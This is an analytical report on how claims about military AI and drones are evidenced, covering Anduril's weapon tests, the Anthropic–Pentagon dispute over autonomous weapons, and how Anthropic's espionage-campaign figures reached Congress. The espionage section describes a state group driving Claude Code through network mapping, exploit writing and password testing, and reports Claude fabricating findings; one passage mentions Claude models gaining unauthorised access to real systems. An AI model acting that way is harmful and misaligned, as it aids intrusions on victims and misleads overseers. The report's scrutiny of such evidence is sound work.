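Anduril answered the reports in a blog post, summarised in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. More than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and Anduril argued that reporters had picked a handful of failures and left out the rest. A spokesperson had told Reuters that the incidents were isolated examples across hundreds of tests, and that failure was an intentional part of the process.

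Anduril also described how it fixed problems. In one Altius trial, engineers paused the demonstration to fix a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and the drone flew successfully two days later. The company fixed the boats' software before testing resumed, and within weeks it had corrected the weaknesses that security reviewers found in the Army's communications system.

Anduril gave the fullest account of Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter. Early models, like many other companies' drones, had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Anduril kept engineers there at its own expense, redesigned the aircraft with Ukrainian units and sent the new version, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. After a Ghost X spun out of control at an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, the company fixed a rotor problem. It reported that 13 Army units had since flown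 Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours. An Army spokesman confirmed part of this account. He told Reuters that the drone had performed strongly in cold, heat and at altitude, but that its power management in extreme cold needed work.

There is a good case for developing weapons as Anduril does, by accepting failures in testing. A company that never fails a test is probably setting itself easy ones, as Martin Marietta did when it rehearsed its land vehicle for DARPA's demonstrations. The Daily Wire pointed out that America has often developed weapons through failure, and included the Corona spy satellite among its examples. Corona failed about a dozen times before it returned any film in 1960, then became one of the most valuable intelligence programmes of the Cold War. Semafor's technology columnist thought that if failing in tests was the worst anyone could say about Anduril, the company was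 doing very well.

It is a weaker defence of the word "battle-ready". Repairs show that a company responds to faults, but a buyer also needs to know how many faults remain. To judge that, the buyer needs the number of failures as well as the number of tests, and Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed. Corona's managers also were not selling the satellite to other governments while it was still failing.

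### Orders before and after the reports

The Pentagon kept placing orders despite the failures, and the table lists some of the main orders. The largest is an Army contract with Anduril, which Fortune (2026) called the company's biggest yet. Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* says it could be worth up to $20 billion, though the Army does not have to spend that much.

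| Date | Buyer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Taiwan | 291 Altius-600M attack drones |
| March 2025 | Britain, through an international fund | Altius drones for Ukraine, £30 million |
| November 2025 | Pentagon | More Altius drones, up to $50 million |
| November 2025 | US Army | Lattice as fire-control software against drones |
| March 2026 | US Army | A contract worth up to $20 billion |
| June 2026 | US Air Force | The first production drone wingmen, from Anduril and General Atomics |
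| August 2026 | Taiwan | 2,032 more Altius drones, NT$26.9 billion |

Buyers may have seen private test results that justified these decisions. They may also have had reasons unrelated to performance, such as Taiwan's dependence on American support.

In June 2026, Taiwan's army fired the Altius at targets at sea for the first time and announced a hit rate of 100 percent, according to ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026). The value of that figure depends on the number of shots. If all *n* shots hit, the true hit rate is above 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95 percent confidence. Two hits out of two would be compatible with a true rate as low as 22 percent, while 30 out of 30 would put it above 90 percent. The firing was also an exercise, with no enemy jamming the signals.

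A more basic problem emerged in September. The first drones had arrived without chargers because the manufacturer's charger came from China and the US government had left it out of its offer. The army had not noticed and still relied on American technicians to recharge the drones, as 自由時報's *數百架ALTIUS無人機來台有電池卻沒充電器形同癱瘓 國軍急亡羊補牢* (2026) reported. The army replied that the drones had arrived fully charged, that their readiness was unaffected and that Anduril had developed a charger without Chinese parts. A month-long test in which soldiers kept the drones running without the supplier's help would have exposed the problem before delivery, though no claim about autonomy was false here.

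By late November Taiwan had received all 291 Altius drones, and the army was evaluating its crews on attacks with two drones working together (愛傳媒's *陸軍無人機比武秀「雙機協同攻擊」 Altius系列將再買2032架* (2026)).

Much of the public evidence about Lattice in 2026 comes from Anduril. After a live-fire exercise in Lithuania in May, the company announced that the software had worked and the targets had been destroyed. Free Press' *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain* argues that this result deserved more scrutiny. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a favorable account of Lattice tracking an underwater drone for the Navy in July, is a company press release. Both company accounts may be accurate, but neither is an independent evaluation.

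An Anduril rocket motor also exploded on a test stand in Mississippi in June 2026. The company called the explosion routine and confirmed it only after WIRED asked, while insiders said the motor programme was behind schedule (The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril's Mississippi test site* (2026)).

### A claim that held up

Anduril's jet drone, Fury, has lived up better to the company's predictions. It is part of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted fighters.

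In September 2025 Anduril said that Fury would fly semiautonomously from its first flight, and that this would let the company "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey (2025), in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). In a semiautonomous flight, the aircraft handles its own controls and follows a plan while a person supervises from the ground. Fury's first flight, on 31 October, was semiautonomous, as Anduril had predicted (Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

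The Air Force used Fury for the programme's first live-fire test in July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). By September Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork between crewed and uncrewed aircraft (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). The Air Force also planned to include its drone wingmen in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

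The claim about early semiautonomous flight held up, but the larger promise of a wingman that fights beside a human pilot is still unproven. The Air Force had already ordered production in June, before it announced the live-fire result. It gave contracts to both Anduril and General Atomics, and had six other companies compete to write the autonomy software (Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). This makes it less dependent on any one company whose claims prove false.

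### Venture capital and the cost of delay

Anduril financed its growth with venture capital, which investors put into young companies in the hope that a few will become enormously valuable. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has argued that venture capital is changing military norms. Venture funds need rapid growth, and a military start-up can achieve it only if governments buy quickly and in bulk. Investors and founders therefore have reason to promote urgent stories about future war, lobby for looser purchasing rules and present a tolerance for failure as a virtue.

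The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Anduril, interviewed Schimpf on its own podcast about Anduril's technology and how to improve military procurement (a16z). Anduril's valuation rose from $30.5 billion when the November 2025 reports appeared to $61 billion by the following July. Brown and Michael's point about biotechnology entrepreneurs applies here, since investors can profit from expectations long before anyone knows whether the weapons work.

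Schwarz's argument explains an incentive, but it doesn't show whether venture-backed weapons perform worse, or by how much. The Pentagon paused L3Harris's software contract too, and L3Harris is a traditional contractor. In the 1980s the Army spent about $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun from a Ford subsidiary, then cancelled it after poor test results. Private money also has an advantage for taxpayers, because a company that develops a drone at its own expense bears the loss if nobody buys it.

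Officials can be impressed by a drone even when no venture fund has promoted it. In February 2026, Vice President JD Vance saw a V-BAT drone, made by the start-up Shield AI, on display in Armenia and said, "It's going to do great things for you guys." Reuters reported the remark in an investigation of crashes and injuries involving the company's drones. The US government had already agreed to the sale, so the display did not cause it.

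The best argument for buying faster is that delay can also kill people. Marine commanders in Iraq asked for mine-resistant trucks in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed many troops in lighter vehicles. Anduril argues that "an 85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late, and Hegseth has used almost the same words.

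The trucks are better evidence against slow decisions than against testing. Testers blew up sample vehicles while the factories were already building more, and the military changed designs as it learned. The 85 percent argument also assumes that someone has measured that figure. Anduril itself says Russian jamming left many drones in Ukraine with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent early in the war. Ukrainian units discovered this within weeks because they were using the drones every day. An army at peace has to test its drones to learn how often they hit, and without those tests Taiwan wouldn't know until an invasion.

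Testing could be quicker. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies mostly failed to involve testers early in a programme, when faults are cheaper to fix. That is a reason to have testers work alongside the engineers from the start, though this will be harder with a smaller test office.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, in response to an acquisition system that was not keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command will work on autonomous and robotic systems across all the services, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). A memo of 30 November set deadlines for preparing the command, which aims to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal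 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army also plans to streamline how it buys autonomous systems (Myers, 2026, *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*).

The way the new command buys will largely determine how much evidence its purchases require. Any programme expensive enough to count as major must go through operational testing under DOT&E's oversight. If the command relies on prototype agreements and the middle tier, independent oversight is guaranteed only for programmes that DOT&E or the defence secretary designates. DOT&E would have to make those choices with a civilian staff of 30. The command could set a stricter rule for itself, such as requiring a trial by ordinary troops, under jamming and without the maker's engineers, before any large order.

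Even good tests help only if someone acts on the results. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, urged the command to learn from earlier systems. One such system is the Patriot air-defence missile, which can operate largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this weakness many times, but nobody had fixed it.

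## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over whether models are fit for autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and it wanted to keep a contract term that ruled out this use. The Pentagon insisted on removing the term and, when Anthropic refused, labelled the company a risk to national security.

### The terms in dispute

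In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

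The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

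That term would not have excluded autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, which defines them much as UN guidance does, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But according to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, which then operates by itself. The Pentagon can also change the directive on its own, as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days. Congress has passed no law on how reliable a military AI model must be.

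Nobody had announced a plan to use Claude in autonomous weapons. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In April, no frontier model was publicly known to be operating inside an autonomous weapon.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

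Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's new secondary name). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two limits.

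The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

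### Are the models reliable enough?

Amodei's statement specified that the task was selecting and engaging targets without supervision, but it gave no conditions, error rate or test result. That made it about as incomplete as many boasts about what models can do. His emails to Michael also described proposed safeguards and explained that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the court's account of those emails includes no measured rate of targeting errors.

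It mentions no official evidence against the claim either. Hegseth had called the concerns understandable, and Parnell replied that the Pentagon did not want such weapons anyway.

In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael raised a different concern about reliability, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, and that testers might miss the change because AI models are opaque.

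This fallback fits badly with a demand for unrestricted use. If a model is too opaque for testers to notice that its maker has altered it, they will also struggle to show that it will choose the right targets in a battle unlike any of their tests. The two problems differ because a saboteur can design a flaw to escape testing. Still, the government's best technical argument against Anthropic gave some support to Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons.

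The Pentagon was well placed to check that warning. Its evaluators already gave Claude prompts modelled on real work and compared its behaviour with human responses. To test targeting, they could have used recorded scenes in which they knew who was a fighter and who was a civilian. Under the rule Kalra applied to driverless cars, about 3,000 scenes without a wrongful strike would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below one in 1,000. The result would apply only to scenes like those tested, but it would have been far more informative than either side's public statements.

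Some later evidence favours Anthropic's position. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those models were not choosing targets, so the incidents support caution about unsupervised AI in general more than they support Anthropic's claim about weapons.

### Who decides how the military uses them?

Officials talked much more about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and Trump wrote that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But a contractual ban does take one decision away from the buyer, even if there is a good reason for it.

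The government relied on three incidents to argue that this was a practical danger:

- Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.
- An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified it as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.
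- In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

The first case would worry any commander, if Michael's account is right. The second did not start the dispute. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, suggests that it led to the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses of Claude, but the court's chronology puts that demand in the previous autumn. The third is the clearest case of Claude's limits getting in the way of government work, though the military used a different version.

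In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief on the government's side, makes a more general case for the Pentagon. He argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. That is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but a weaker reason to forbid every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. The company accepted that the Pentagon had the right to switch vendors and offered to help it do so.

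The two sides could have treated Claude's reliability as a separate question from who had authority over its use. Aircraft makers publish the speed above which the wings may fail, but this doesn't give them authority over how an air force uses its planes. A contract could have barred Claude from autonomous targeting until the Pentagon's own testers found that its error rate was within an agreed limit. Officials would then have decided when the model was ready, using their own test results. This would not have settled the argument over surveillance, where Anthropic objected mainly on principle, and Hegseth might have rejected any condition that came from a vendor.

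### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system | "Any person" manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
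| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the designation and the wider bans in March. In August she ruled them illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She found no "articulable basis" for believing the company would sabotage its model. Michael's "very close" email counted against the government, as did its talks with Anthropic about using a newer model, Mythos. Michael had also written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules make that the job of the under secretary for intelligence.

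The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) read the 2018 law more broadly. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority held that this could count as manipulation even if the company's intentions were noble. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated.

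Lin's ruling was still in effect when ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the D.C. Circuit's decision. That decision leaves the other designation in place, so Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, the company petitioned for a rehearing. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

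Neither case turned on whether Claude could safely run a weapon.

### What the rival companies accepted

OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the principle of human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. This is a looser limit than Anthropic's, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor, told his staff in a leaked memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater".

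A company might accept "all lawful uses" because it expects the Pentagon to be careful, or because it wants the contract, without claiming that its model is fit for every such use. The rivals' silence, which Hegseth held up as a contrast, is therefore poor evidence that their models were reliable enough. Amodei's claim was about frontier systems in general, so it covered the rivals' models too. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

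### How far to trust a seller that admits a limit

There is a good argument for believing Anthropic more than a company that boasts. It refused after Hegseth had spelled out the punishment, and it later estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it at least half its revenue from defence-related customers. A refusal like this is a costly signal, because a company loses more by refusing if its product works and the sale would have been good than if the product would have failed and left it with the blame. Amodei had also made the same argument privately, in a detailed email on 15 January, and the military's terms had included the ban on autonomous warfare all along, so Anthropic did not invent its position for publicity.

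But by refusing, Anthropic also drew attention to its caution. Claude surged in popularity with consumers during the dispute, according to TechCentral.ie, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. The government cited reports that the company's revenue grew that spring, but Lin gave them little weight because she had already suspended the bans by then. The loss estimates also call for some caution, since Anthropic produced them for a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case. Amodei's statement was also partly promotional. It described Claude as widely used for "mission-critical applications", and readers may find that easier to believe from a company that has just admitted a weakness.

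Anthropic's willingness to accept the consequences of refusing is better evidence that it was sincere than that Claude was unreliable. A company can turn down work its product would do well, as Anthropic did with surveillance. Amodei's main fear there was that AI would be very good at assembling scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

The best reason to take Anthropic's statement at face value would be test results from before the dispute showing frequent targeting errors. It would also be more credible if Anthropic had quietly turned down similar work elsewhere, or if it lifted the ban once its models passed a suitable test. The reputational explanation would be more likely if Anthropic had forecast internally that a public refusal would win more business than it lost, if it had sold Claude for equally dangerous unsupervised work, or if it kept citing unreliability after its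 own tests had stopped showing it. Revenue growth would not distinguish between the two explanations, because a company releasing better models might have grown anyway.

Both explanations may be partly right, and an official can order a test without choosing between them. If soldiers urgently need a weapon, as they needed armoured trucks in Iraq, people can die while officials wait for the results. In this case the Pentagon had said it did not want the weapon, so it had time to wait.

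## The 2025 espionage report: how "80 to 90 percent" reached Congress

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Within five weeks, members of both houses of Congress were citing the figure, often in words that changed its meaning.

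### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a software framework the hackers built around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the framework gave Claude smaller jobs, such as mapping the target's network, looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

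Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that reached Claude. At the peak, several arrived every second, too fast for anyone to type. In its online summary, Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Such speed is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage. Anthropic did not publish the counts or the formula behind its estimate.

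Anthropic also didn't make clear what the percentage is a share of. It wrote that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" while people supervised, then put the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The tactical-work figure and the description of people as supervisors can't both be exact, because if people only supervised, Claude did all the tactical work. In the online summary, Anthropic applied the 80 to 90 percent to "the campaign".

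Anthropic could see only what happened inside Claude, so it had to guess at much of the human effort. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

Anthropic did state important limits. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. People also chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In its summary, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. It gave no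 rate for the fabrications, so readers could not tell how reliable Claude's share of the work was.

### Minutes, actions or decisions

Anthropic's report includes two worked examples that list what Claude did, what the human operator did and how long each took. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude's share of their combined time was therefore between 86 percent (60 of 70 minutes) and 99 percent (240 of 242 minutes).

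The other example, copying a database, took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. The table compares three ways of calculating Claude's share in each example.

| What one counts | Breaking in | Copying a database |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Listed actions | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Decisions to go ahead | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Counting actions gives results within Anthropic's range, though the company did not say it used this method. The list could easily have been longer or shorter. For instance, "Maps attack surface" and "Approves exploitation" each count as one action.

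Decisions are just as hard to count. Claude made many small ones, such as which passwords to try on which systems, and counting them would raise its share well above zero. But the operator made the decisions that determined whether a break-in happened.

If the machine's share of the work is measured in minutes, even an old password-cracking program left running overnight would score nearly 100 percent. The share also depends on whether development time is counted. Suppose three programmers each spent four 40-hour weeks building the framework, and all 30 targets took the longest times in both examples. Claude would have worked for 300 hours and the operators for 15, so Claude's share would be 95 percent. Including the programmers' 480 hours would reduce it to 38 percent. If the group then used the same framework on 300 targets instead of 30, the share would rise to 83 percent.

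The best measure depends on what an official wants to know. For assigning blame, it is the decisions, which people made. An official planning defences needs to know how many more attacks the same hackers can now run, and Anthropic's other estimate is more useful for that. Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. At 2 to 10 minutes per approval, one operator could clear between 48 and 240 approvals in an eight-hour day, so human approval would hardly slow the hackers down. Those review times look short, however, for people who had to check all of Claude's claims for fabrications, and if each approval took an hour, the operator could clear only eight a day.

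### The committee's letter and its footnotes

On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Amodei, asking him to testify about the campaign. Of the letter's twelve footnotes, the first cites Anthropic's report and ten others read "Id at 1", evidently referring back to it. The remaining one cites a Wall Street Journal article that is unlikely to be an independent check, because it was published on the same day as the report. The committee cited no government agency, victim or outside researcher.

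It did copy the claim with some care. The table lists what happened to the limits and qualifications in Anthropic's report.

| In Anthropic's report | What the committee did |
|---|---|
| The share refers to tactical work | Kept it ("tactical workload") |
| Claude overstated and fabricated findings | Kept it |
| The hackers relied on ordinary tools | Kept it ("commodity security utilities") |
| People approved three kinds of step | Kept two, left out the use of stolen passwords |
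| People chose the targets | Dropped it |
| Fabrication is an obstacle to full autonomy | Dropped it |
| Anthropic could see only the use of Claude | Dropped it |
| Anthropic inferred the share from pace, volume and patterns | Shortened this to "analysis and telemetry" |
| "We believe" this is the first documented case | Changed "believe" to "concluded" |

The most serious omission is Anthropic's admission that it could see only the use of Claude. Without it, readers may not realize that the figure could leave out some human work. The word "telemetry" adds to the problem by suggesting that an instrument measured the share.

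The committee attributed the main claims to Anthropic, but then wrote in its own voice, without a footnote, that the incident "demonstrates" what a state-sponsored hacking group can now accomplish with commercial American AI. Anyone who quoted that sentence would be quoting Congress, although the evidence came from one company.

### How the figure changed

Politicians soon used stronger wording. Senator Chris Murphy wrote on X that AI was "going to destroy us" without regulation, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). The same article called the attack "fully automated", although Anthropic had said it was not. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, called it "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*.

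On 2 December Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal policy on cyberattacks. They said Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of "the operation" without "any human involvement", and did not mention the fabrications or the human approvals. They asked six sensible questions, including when Anthropic had told the government and whether the hackers had targeted federal agencies, but not how the share was calculated.

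Anthropic stretched the figure before the politicians did. Its 13-page report applied the figure to "tactical work," but its summary, which the senators cited, applied it to "the campaign." A busy legislative aide would probably read the summary first.

### The December hearing

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to the joint hearing of two subcommittees on 17 December. According to the transcript, House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham told members that the hackers had automated 80 to 90 percent of "the work that previously required humans to do". This changed the meaning of the figure again, making it a claim about how much human labour Claude replaced. That claim is hard to support from Claude's logs, because hackers have used automatic scanners and password crackers for decades.

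Graham's written statement was more careful. It described the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks and called the ten-person comparison a "preliminary estimate". It also said that Claude had frequently made things up, that people had approved the key steps, that most attempted intrusions had failed and that the attack methods were not new. In the spoken version, Graham mentioned that only a handful of intrusions had succeeded but left out the fabrications, and no member brought them up.

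Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, admitted that many members felt "really unqualified" to discuss the subject. He described attacks with "little to no human interaction" and later asked Google's witness how defenders could match the "80 to 90 percent". Morgan Luttrell thought that AI had cut the number of attackers needed from hundreds to two or three, a far larger reduction than Graham had estimated. Members asked useful questions about how Anthropic had detected the campaign and why it had taken about two weeks, but nobody asked how the company had reached its percentage.

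Descriptions of where the victims were also changed. Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack on "U.S. organizations", and another witness wrote of targets across the United States. Lee later described "approximately 30 US targets" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Graham's statement referred to foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not published a list of targets, and nothing it had published supported the claim that all 30 were in the United States.

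All four witnesses worked for companies that sell AI or security products, or invested in them. Graham asked for government testing of models, better channels for sharing information about attacks and continued limits on chip exports to China. The House Homeland Security Committee had also cited Anthropic's report in its invitation to Eddy Zervigon, whose company sells encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. He asked for money to help agencies adopt it. These may all be good policies, and an attack in which Claude did half the work would support them about as well as one in which it did 90 percent. Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, both Democrats, also cited Chinese cyberattacks when they criticised President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

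### What Congress did next

Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, offered to set up a working group with the industry. Thanedar had urged Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks, and the two witnesses who answered agreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing paper *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), the law expired on 30 January 2026, and Congress was still considering its renewal when the paper was updated four days later.

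That paper shows both the value and the limits of a neutral summary. The researchers wrote that the hackers had "allegedly" automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, and added that some experts doubted how autonomous or successful it was. But they also wrote that the hackers had targeted the code behind Claude, although Graham had told Congress that nobody had compromised it. And when they asked whether government testing of AI models should be mandatory, they described the existing tests in phrases that match Graham's written testimony word for word. Anthropic had supplied both the evidence of a problem and some of the language Congress would use to discuss a remedy.

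CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave lawmakers closed briefings in 2026, including one with OpenAI for the Homeland Security Committee. Ogles planned another hearing, this time on a newer model, Claude Mythos.

### The security researchers' objections

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as internet addresses or file signatures. Other organisations use these to check whether the same hackers have broken into their systems, and outsiders could have used them to test parts of Anthropic's account. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. Private sharing helps those organisations defend themselves but leaves the public and congressional aides without that evidence when they judge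 the report.

MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, now has an entry on the campaign in its public catalogue of hacking methods. The entry lists more than two dozen techniques and cites the same source for nearly all of them. It is useful to defenders, but a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

Beaumont also objected that the hackers had used ordinary tools that defenders already know how to detect. Anthropic agreed about the tools but argued that this made the campaign more worrying, because other groups could copy it without inventing anything. Whether that is right depends on how much Claude contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attack but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. Her objection bears most directly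 on the percentage, and Anthropic's published answers do not resolve it.

Sceptics could also misread the figure. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm and doubted that the hackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. "Why do the models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time," he asked. Anthropic had given the figure as the share of the work done by Claude, not as a success rate, and most of the intrusions failed.

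Others attacked the company's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told Senator Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their own favour (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). Anthropic does gain when officials believe that its models are powerful and that the government should test them. But Anthropic also told customers in the report that spies had launched their campaign with Claude before the company detected them, and that Claude had made up results, which a pure advertisement would probably have left out.

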